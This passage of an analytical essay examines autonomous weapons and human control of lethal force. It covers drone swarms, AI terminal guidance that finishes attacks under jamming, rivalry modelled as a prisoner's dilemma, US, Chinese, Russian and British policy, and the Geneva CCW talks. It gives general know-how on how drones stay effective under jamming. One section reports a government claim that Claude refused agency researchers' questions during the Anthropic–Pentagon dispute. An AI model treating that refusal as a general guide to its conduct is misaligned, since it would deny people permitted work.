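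"One operator" also leaves out many of the people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a swarm for the same programme, lists five human roles, including an engineer who looked after faulty robots and staff who launched and recovered the swarm. Another gap is between the planned and actual fleet sizes. One team designed its system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) gives the team's whole fleet for the final exercise as 183, of which 139 could fly.

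Trials with weapons have been smaller. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (February 2026) describes an American test with live munitions in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they struck three targets at the same time. He gave general orders, and software on the drones divided up the work. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports that the Russian state company Rostec said in April that one operator had run ten loitering munitions. In Rostec's account, one drone finds a target and sends the coordinates to the others, the operator confirms the target, and all ten attack.

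Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that China's state broadcaster has claimed a single soldier can control more than 200 drones, but that nobody has independently verified this. The same article gives a much lower ratio, one drone to one pilot, for the kind of team in the strait. In October 2026, the pilot of an American F-22 gave tactical instructions in flight to an uncrewed YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out.

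If Rostec's account of its test is right, the number of approvals needed depends on the number of targets and hardly at all on the number of machines. Ten munitions sent against one target need one decision. A hundred drones that each propose a target every ten minutes produce ten proposals a minute. At 30 seconds per proposal, that would keep five reviewers constantly busy, or one for every 20 drones. CSIS counts three to six people per drone today, so flying a hundred at once would take several hundred people. A force that kept five reviewers would still save nearly all of them. It would need more reviewers if the proposals came in bursts, and it would need a link to every drone. Large numbers of drones make human approval more expensive but not impossible, so a force that drops it for this reason is doing so to save money on reviewers.

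### How a jammed drone finishes its attack

In the Ukrainian drones that work this way, a pilot flies towards the enemy by watching the drone's camera feed, finds a vehicle and marks it on his screen. An onboard computer tracks the marked object from one picture to the next and signals when it has a lock. From then on the drone can steer itself. On the flight that NPR watched, the pilot saw a red flash, let go of the stick, and did nothing more while the drone flew at the car. The company says its software can steer the drone for the last 500 metres.

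If the link fails after the drone has locked onto its target, the attack continues. Russian jamming is the usual cause, but the drone's own movements can also break the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gives the example of the Hornet in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The Hornet communicates through a Starlink terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

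A human has chosen the target in all of this. The pilot approves it before the drone locks on, then loses his veto for a few seconds. If a child runs out beside the vehicle in that time, the pilot can't stop the drone, whether or not he still has a video feed. That is a real loss, though artillery crews have always accepted it.

AI guidance seems to raise hit rates by a lot, but the evidence is weak. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that The Fourth Law claims its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. The claim comes from the seller and doesn't include the hit rates with and without the module. It does imply that drones without the module hit at most 50 percent of the time, and at most 20 percent where the rate rose fivefold. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but that number would also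 go up if the army bought more modules and the hit rate stayed the same.

The module starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. If it doubles the hit rate, which is the low end of the company's claim, each hit costs at most 60 percent of what it did before. This is a strong reason to automate the last 500 metres, and a force can get the whole benefit while a person still chooses every target.

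Fibre-optic cable also overcomes jamming, and it keeps the person connected. The drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture out of reach of radio jammers. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. The pilot can approve the target, watch it until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment, and so keeps the veto that is lost with target lock. A cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and fast jets manoeuvring over a strait can't trail one. Russia has also used mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals. Jamming therefore makes it harder to keep a person connected, and how much harder depends on distance and the type of machine.

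Neither the lock nor the cable allows an attack on a target that nobody has seen yet, far beyond a cable's range and without a working radio link. Only a machine that finds its own targets can do that. It also sends no signal that could reveal its operator's position.

### Whether anyone fields drones that choose alone

In late 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether humans still controlled the weapons in use. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group behind *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), wrote in August that autonomous weapons were now reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. Zhluktenko said the same month that every system then in use largely kept a human in the loop. In November, as the weapons talks in Geneva opened, NPR's report on WGCU stated that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza "are still controlled remotely by humans".

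The best evidence is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front line. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Hindustan Times, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas to reach an operator. Two carried unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers, so investigators could read which objects the software had been trained to attack. The drone that missed was probably heading for propane tanks.

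A drone without an antenna is not under remote control, so NPR's sentence cannot be true of every weapon in Ukraine. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress Russian recklessness, but they are describing hardware and readable code, which are harder to exaggerate than intentions.

What the drone chose is less certain. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) calls it a "less comprehensive" form of autonomy, because people had picked the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. If the station was the target, the drone resembled a homing missile programmed to hit a particular part of a building. If the operators had specified only propane tanks within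 a small area, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. The code fits the second reading better, since it described a category of object. In either case, people had limited the drone to one small place, and nobody could intervene after launch.

Operator control of the Russian V2U was already in doubt, and Salon adds that the examples recovered in late 2025 lacked the external communications equipment of earlier ones. That makes operator control after launch very unlikely. The missing equipment doesn't show how well the V2U picks its targets.

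It is less clear whether Ukraine's own drones have selected targets themselves. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* reports that about ten drones nicknamed "Terminator" flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024, then switched to a mode in which AI searched for and attacked targets. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, doubts whether autonomous quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut, apparently the same ones, selected targets themselves, because other reports describe them as pre-programmed. She also relays a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, that a drone had selected targets in Crimea with no link to a pilot, though it was not in mass production. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade's Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" may mean that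 the drone chooses its target, or only that it flies itself to one a person has marked.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as keeping the operator. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects the operator to stay in the short and medium term, but the operator he describes guides a drone to an area, where the drone loses contact and searches for the target by itself. Under the definitions used here, that operator keeps direction but loses both approval and veto.

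Most likely, Russia has used drones that choose their own targets within an area people picked, Ukraine has at least tried them, and people on both sides still choose the targets for nearly all strikes. McAuliffe finds no reliable count but thinks that even drones with any kind of AI guidance are a small percentage of the millions deployed. Outsiders will find it hard to track the spread of drones that choose their own targets, since investigators at Zaporizhzhia could identify them only because the software was not encrypted.

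### Which human step survives

The table sorts the tasks by what a person can still do. Somebody still gives direction in all of them.

| Task | Can a person approve each target? | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strike with a working link | Yes | Yes |
| Attack by a fibre-optic drone | Yes | Yes, until impact |
| Dogfight with an identified enemy | Yes, the opponent but not each shot | Yes, if the pilot reacts in time |
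| Ten munitions against one target | Yes, once for all ten | While the link lasts |
| Drone with target lock, then jammed | Yes, before the lock | No |
| Swarm that proposes targets faster than its reviewers can check | Only in groups | While the link lasts |
| Ship's gun against many fast missiles | No | Yes, often too late for the first shot |
| Drone that searches for targets without a link | No | No |

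The last row is the only one in which a person has neither power, so all control has to be exercised beforehand. More reviewers, a cable or a relay aircraft can move a task up the table, and an enemy with a better jammer can move it down. The four aircraft over the strait start in the first row, with a pilot who has minutes to consider each boat and just enough attention for four machines. They move directly to the last row when the jamming begins before he has accepted any target.

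## Whether rivalry between great powers forces the human out

Fast missiles and jamming take the human out of particular tasks. According to the argument from rivalry, a government will give up human approval even where there is time for it and a working link, because it expects its rival to do so and does not want to fight at a disadvantage. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, puts this in everyday terms in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He says American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing "because we're going to have to be able to respond".

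### A game with two players

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval of attacks or remove it. If only one removes it, that state gains a military advantage *a* and the other loses as much. A state that removes approval also loses *m* through its unsupervised machines' mistakes, which include lost battles and attacks on civilian ships. Such machines may also start or widen a war that neither government wants. That risk lowers each state's payoff by *e* if only one has removed approval, and by *E* if both have. If both keep approval, each state's payoff is 0.

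The table uses invented values (*a* = 5, *m* = 1, *e* = 1, *E* = 3) and gives A's result first.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, 3 |
| A removes approval | 3, −6 | −4, −4 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 3 by removing it and 0 by keeping it. If B removes approval, A gets −4 by removing it and −6 by keeping it. A therefore does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with −4, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither state is aggressive, since each would be content if both kept human approval.

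But the result depends on the numbers. If the rival keeps human approval, removing it is the better response only if *a* > *m* + *e*, and if the rival has removed it, only if *a* > *m* + *E* − *e*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold, and small changes in the values can make either one false.

| Change from the first case | Only state to remove | Both remove | Only state to keep | Best choice |
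|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −4 | −6 | Remove, whatever the rival does |
| Machines lose battles or hit the wrong things (*m* = 6) | −2 | −9 | −6 | Keep, whatever the rival does |
| Two unsupervised forces are far more dangerous than one (*E* = 8) | 3 | −9 | −6 | The opposite of what the rival does |
| One unsupervised force is nearly as dangerous as two (*e* = 5, *E* = 6) | −1 | −7 | −10 | The same as the rival does |

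When the machines are bad enough, removing the human is a mistake even if a rival has already done it. In the case with *E* = 8, a state gains by removing approval first, but its rival then does better to keep approval, so rivalry forces out the humans on at most one side. The rival keeps approval because a second unsupervised force would make an unwanted war much more likely. In the last case, neither state wants to remove approval first, so both can keep it if each can convince the other that it will do so.

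Whether rivalry forces the human out is therefore an empirical question about whether *a* is large compared with the other disadvantages. Petraeus and Flanagan claim that it is when they write that the side that waits will lose. They are surely right about a ship under attack by eight fast missiles, but their claim is much harder to believe for a convoy that has fifteen minutes to deal with an approaching missile boat. Since *a* varies so much between tasks, a state has little reason to make one choice for its whole force.

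The table also leaves out a option states have, which is to build machines that can attack without approval but still require approval. If dropping the requirement takes only an order and a change of settings, a state that discovers its rival has dropped it is at a disadvantage for hours rather than for the whole war. Fear of being the only state to keep the human in the loop is then a reason to build and test such machines, but a much weaker reason to let them attack without approval. This is less reassuring if the first hours decide the war. In a crisis, two states that can both switch quickly may also each worry that the other is about to do so.

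Rival states would find it hard to know whether the other had removed the human from the loop. When people play a prisoner's dilemma many times, they can keep cooperating by punishing anyone who stops, but only if they can see who stopped. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer approved a strike. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia learned how the Russian drones picked their targets only because the software was unencrypted. A state may therefore respond as if a rival had removed the human when it hadn't.

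### When machines answer machines

*E* is larger than *e* because two unsupervised forces can react to each other. Suppose two fleets of uncrewed boats patrol the same waters, and both governments have set them to return one shot for each shot they count. Decoys and radar echoes make each fleet count six shots for every five the other fires, so each reply is 20 percent larger than the fire it answers.

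If one fleet fires ten shots by mistake and each reply takes ten seconds, the tenth reply, after 100 seconds, contains about 62 shots, and the twentieth, after 200 seconds, contains about 380. Neither government has ordered an escalation, and since the first mistaken shots both fleets have only returned fire.

In general, if each force fires *r* shots for every shot it counts, and counts *q* shots for every shot fired at it, each reply is *rq* times as large as the last. The exchange grows if *rq* is above 1 and shrinks if *rq* is below 1. If the governments had told their boats to answer only three quarters of the shots they counted, *rq* would have been 0.9, and the twentieth reply would have been about one shot.

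Speed does not appear in that product, so machines don't escalate merely because they are fast. People who count shots badly and answer each one can escalate too. But if an officer needed ten minutes to approve each reply, the same twenty replies would take more than three hours. In that time someone could notice that the first shots were a mistake, telephone the other side and stop. The human is useful here because of the delay, which believers in hyperwar want to eliminate.

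The example also overstates the danger in one way, because boats and aircraft run out of ammunition. Four aircraft with two missiles each have only eight missiles, so they can't fire 380 times. The exchange keeps growing only if the machines can call on other forces, which is what networked forces are meant to do. A cap on the whole force would therefore help, as would a rule that machines may defend themselves but may not call in others without a person's consent.

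Machines can also make escalation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Calling it off would have been harder if a crew had died. Having an uncrewed aircraft at risk and a human deciding how to respond is close to the best combination for avoiding a war. If software had already retaliated, Trump could not have made that decision.

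### What American policy allows

The United States has never had a general rule that a human must approve each attack. The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in force since 25 January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office in charge of the 2023 rewrite, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

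The directive instead requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The 2023 version gave programme staff a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and set up a working group to help them through it, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. If a rival's machines seemed to be winning, the Pentagon could remove human approval from a weapon without breaking its own policy.

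Officials don't always describe the policy this way. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That can't be right in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the weapons the directive calls autonomous can attack without anyone's approval. Perhaps he meant that a person always launches the weapon and is responsible for it, which is direction rather than approval.

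President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. It was due at the start of September, and CSIS notes that the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. No new version seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the department would rewrite the directive too quickly. Horowitz was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work. In the game's terms, he thinks American officers will notice if *m* is large.

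Other documents show the direction of the pressure more clearly. In January 2026 Hegseth called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" and ordered that contracts let the department put AI models to "any lawful use". On 28 September he signed a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, and calls for legal reviews of these weapons to be finished within ten days of the reviewers getting the information they need. The memo leaves the rules for using the weapons as they were. Rivalry can still weaken human control this way without changing the human's place in the loop, because people have less time to find out how a weapon fails before anyone relies on it.

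The targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closest to the game's reasoning. It says only that American forces may need completely autonomous systems, and gives adversaries' advances in AI as one reason. It also says that relying on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply, according to NDTV. Together, the doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop suggest that the department wants to be able to remove the human, though it says it has not done so.

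### The dispute with Anthropic

The same wish to keep the option open led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models and supplied them for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose chronology follows the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

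Amodei held that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. His company argued that Hegseth was punishing it for saying so in public. In a later petition to the court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

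The department argued that it was risky to depend on a supplier that might refuse its requests. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. It also argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out these reasons, which the majority of the appeals court found reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

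Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under one of them, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require bad intent because that law covers risks from "any person". The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malice.

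Both rulings still stood in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

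Neither court had to decide whether a machine may attack without human approval, but the dispute shows who will make that decision in the United States if Congress doesn't legislate. If the department is right that a human is always in the loop, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare forbade nothing that the department was doing. The department may have rejected the ban anyway because it wants to be free to remove the human later. Or it may have objected to any company having a say over lawful operations, whatever the subject, in which case it would have rejected the ban even if the United States had no rivals. Both reasons probably played a part, but only the first supports the argument that rivalry forces the human out.

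### Congress and the new command

In June 2026, as part of its annual defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would write the human's role into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules would require systems to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how the software selected targets. They would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement and set up a register of failures and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

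The draft goes further than the directive because it protects the veto, but how much further is uncertain. If a stop button that jamming disables counts as a way to intervene, the four aircraft over the strait could qualify and still be impossible to stop. If the button has to work when needed, a weapon that attacks out of contact would seem to be illegal. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check weapons against enemies who adapt, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

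The rules may never become law. A vote to take up the Senate's bill failed in July, and the Senate has not returned to it. The House passed its own version, 216 to 212, and staff from the two chambers have been negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish. The rules could still be revived after that, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who helped write the text that the committee adopted, is in line to become its chairman.

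Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is also a response to rivalry, but mostly over how quickly and cheaply weapons can be built. At its announcement on 30 September he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. The mission his staff approved is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. An army can do all of that with a person approving each target.

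The command also depends partly on Congress. Vincent writes that creating it requires a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in an October article, describes an easier route, in which the president sets up the command under existing law and notifies Congress within 60 days. Even then, the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to its memo of 30 November, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

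The US administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Both sums are part of a $350 billion package that Congress has not passed, and the House's budget resolution would allow only $60 billion for the whole package. The proposed build-up is large, but so far it is a plan to buy machines, with no stated plan for who will approve what they attack.

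### China's narrow definition

China's government says it opposes autonomous weapons that it considers unacceptable. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

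If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon qualifies. An army has no use for a machine that attacks its own side as readily as the enemy, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The Israeli Harpy is lethal, works alone and can't be recalled, but it does not qualify because it attacks only radars and does not learn. The drones at Zaporizhzhia would not qualify either if their software did not change after launch.

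The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people always control and can suspend at any time. The Harpy does not fit that description either. A wide range of weapons, including most of those people disagree about, is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. China could field all of them without contradicting its definition of what it opposes.

The Chinese army's equipment is consistent with either keeping humans in the loop or removing them. Its September 2025 parade included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. State television has claimed that one soldier can control more than 200 drones. Nobody has verified this, and even if it is true, a human is still involved. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US Secretary of Defense, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as capable of full autonomy,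 including lethal strikes. Such advertising is weak evidence of what the drones can do, and weaker evidence of how China's own army would use them. Chinese military theorists disagree about whether machines should replace people at all.

American officials can still cite such advertisements as a reason to prepare, and Chinese officials can cite the American targeting doctrine. Each government has evidence that its rival wants the ability to remove the human, but not that the rival has used it.

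### Russia and Britain

Russia accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but insists that each state may decide how. It has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition may not cover the V2U, the Russian weapon most likely to be choosing its own targets.

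In November 2025 Russia also announced that it had formed a separate military branch for uncrewed machines, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Ukraine had created its own the year before. Russia does seem to have copied its rival here, but it copied a form of organization, and most of the drones in that organization have human pilots.

Britain has also left itself free to field a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, though it words its policy differently. Its defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Setting limits is prior control, which doesn't require that anyone be able to stop the weapon once it is launched. Article 36 had asked in 2013 how much human control ministers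 were promising, and the 2022 policy made the amount depend on context.

British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Britain's 2025 defence review nevertheless planned a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons across the services to find and strike targets faster. It also proposed that uncrewed and expendable systems provide most of the army's striking power. Both changes would give the people who approve targets more nominations to review. Whether their review is real or only nominal will depend on staffing and the evidence they are given, and the 2022 policy specifies neither.

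### Where the rivals have agreed

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments deeply distrusted each other at the time, and the prisoner's dilemma predicts that at least one of them would have refused.

The most likely explanation is that states do not face a prisoner's dilemma over nuclear weapons. A state with missiles on submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little by letting a machine launch them a few minutes earlier, and *a* is small. The harm from a wrong launch would be immense. Each side therefore does better to keep the human whatever the other does, which makes it easy to promise to do so.

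The Soviet Union seems to have reached the same conclusion without making a promise. In the early 1980s, according to the journalist David Hoffman, its leaders considered a system that would have launched a retaliatory strike by itself if American missiles had killed them, but they built one that left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. They kept those officers even though they feared a surprise attack and had very little time to respond, the conditions in which, according to the argument from rivalry, states will remove the human.

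The Lima statement is easy to overrate. Two leaders endorsed it, but it is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and only that software's output to go on could be in the same position as the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. Biden left office two months after the statement. Neither government seems to have withdrawn the commitment since, but neither has made it binding.

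The Senate's draft would do part of this for the United States alone, by forbidding the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Both chambers would still have to agree on the draft before the January deadline. For now the American commitment is presidential policy, which a president can change.

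The agreement disproves the general claim that great powers cannot keep humans in the loop while they compete. But it does not show that the two countries could make a similar agreement about missile boats or drones, where the advantage of removing the human may be larger and an error would kill dozens of people instead of millions.

### Whether any state has followed its rival

No public evidence shows a state removing human approval because a rival had removed it. The best-documented cases have other explanations. Navies, for example, need automatic defensive guns because missiles are fast, and would need them even if a human had aimed every missile.

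The war in Ukraine is the most likely place to find a real case of rivalry forcing the human out. Ukraine reportedly tried drones that searched for their own targets near Bakhmut in 2024, and Russia's V2U entered service in February 2025. That order is consistent with Russia responding to Ukraine. But both armies also faced heavy jamming, which gives each a reason to want such drones regardless of what the other has. Nobody has produced an order or statement in which either side cites the other's removal of operators as its reason. Azhnyuk, who sells guidance software, warned that Ukraine would lose if only Russia let AI decide, which is an argument for acting before Russia does.

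The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since armies keep their reasons secret and their software settings even more so. Still, anyone who claims that rivalry forces states to remove the human from the loop should be able to name a state that has done it. Rivalry has visibly led governments to buy more machines and to word their policies so that they could let those machines attack alone. The revised Directive 3000.09 will be a useful test if the Pentagon publishes it. A version that drops the senior review and cites Chinese weapons as the reason would be the first good evidence that a great power is removing the human because it expects its rival to do so.

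## What international rules would allow

No treaty requires a person to approve an attack or to be able to stop one. A state that takes its operators out of the loop breaks no specific international rule, though it can still break the general law of war by how it uses its weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed a rule for autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, in wording that both Russia and the United States could accept.

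### What existing law requires

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Attackers must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions whether they use rifles or autonomous swarms.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group is named, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For the uncrewed aircraft over the strait, lawyers would ask whether the software can distinguish missile boats from ferries and trawlers in the waters where the navy plans to use it. They might conclude that the aircraft could be used lawfully only in empty sea, or only if a pilot approves each target. A review can therefore put a human back in the loop. But the state's own lawyers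 conduct it, and the state need not publish their findings.

The United States and Turkey never joined the Protocol. American forces still review their weapons under their own rules, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes.

At the 2025 talks, the United States argued that the law of war does not itself require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted this but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law. Both can be right, because a law can require a result without specifying how to achieve it. But under the British position, the case for keeping a human in the loop depends on evidence that compliance requires one, so anyone who wants a human to approve attacks regardless of that evidence needs a new rule.

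### Which weapons the September text covers

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

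EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25 as covering a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch said on the record that only capability counts. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he explained that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose. The Pentagon, by contrast, classifies a weapon by how people intend to use it.

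However, a weapon falls outside the description if people have already chosen a "specific group of targets" for it. It is unclear how this exception fits with a test of capability, because the exception depends on what people did before the attack, while the test depends on what the machine could do.

States also argued over the order of the words. The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a civil-society participant's account in OhmyNews. Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could pass as a "specific group". A machine that picked its victims from everyone who matched the profile would then escape the rules.

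Pakistan's side lost, but the explanation in den Bosch gave largely meets its concern. He said the attackers must have determined the group themselves, and gave a particular formation as an example. A category within which the machine chooses does not qualify. But his explanation appears only in the meeting's record, and a state that prefers a looser reading can say the agreed text permits it.

The description also covers more than the machine that strikes. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which EJIL: Talk! interprets as parts that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers components "operating together". In den Bosch thought this meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! casts doubt on this. In a network, one sensor may find the target,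 a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. Any of these parts might then need a legal review. That would bring the rules closer to the CSIS proposal to treat target-assigning software as a weapon, though it is not clear that the delegates intended this.

### How the phrase on human control changed

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026), the experts' working draft at the start of the year, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch had moved the phrase from the part that restated existing law to the part with rules specific to autonomous weapons, which made it look more like a new rule. Some observers wanted the text to go further and state that people must always keep control of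 a weapon's critical functions.

By early September, paragraph 36 of the draft spelled out what the phrase meant. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists four components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the weapon's use is legal and ethical;
- limits on the type of target, area, time, scale and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
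- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

During the final week, the phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". OhmyNews reports that the United States led the states that wanted the new wording, which included Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the original. Egypt objected that control is meaningful only if judgment comes first, and that a state might now claim to comply by fitting the machine with safety devices.

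Egypt's objection is sound. In the old phrase "human" applies to both nouns, but in the new one it may apply only to "judgment". Software that keeps a drone inside a boundary is arguably a form of control.

Ireland and Norway secured a sentence that partly undoes the damage: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People must use that judgment to decide which measures the law of war requires, and then carry them out. A safety device is not enough if nobody has considered whether it suits the place and time.

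The last night's changes included deletions as well as changes to word order. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing the references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Each reportedly brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and proposed changes faster than small delegations could respond.

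### Approval, veto and prior limits under the text

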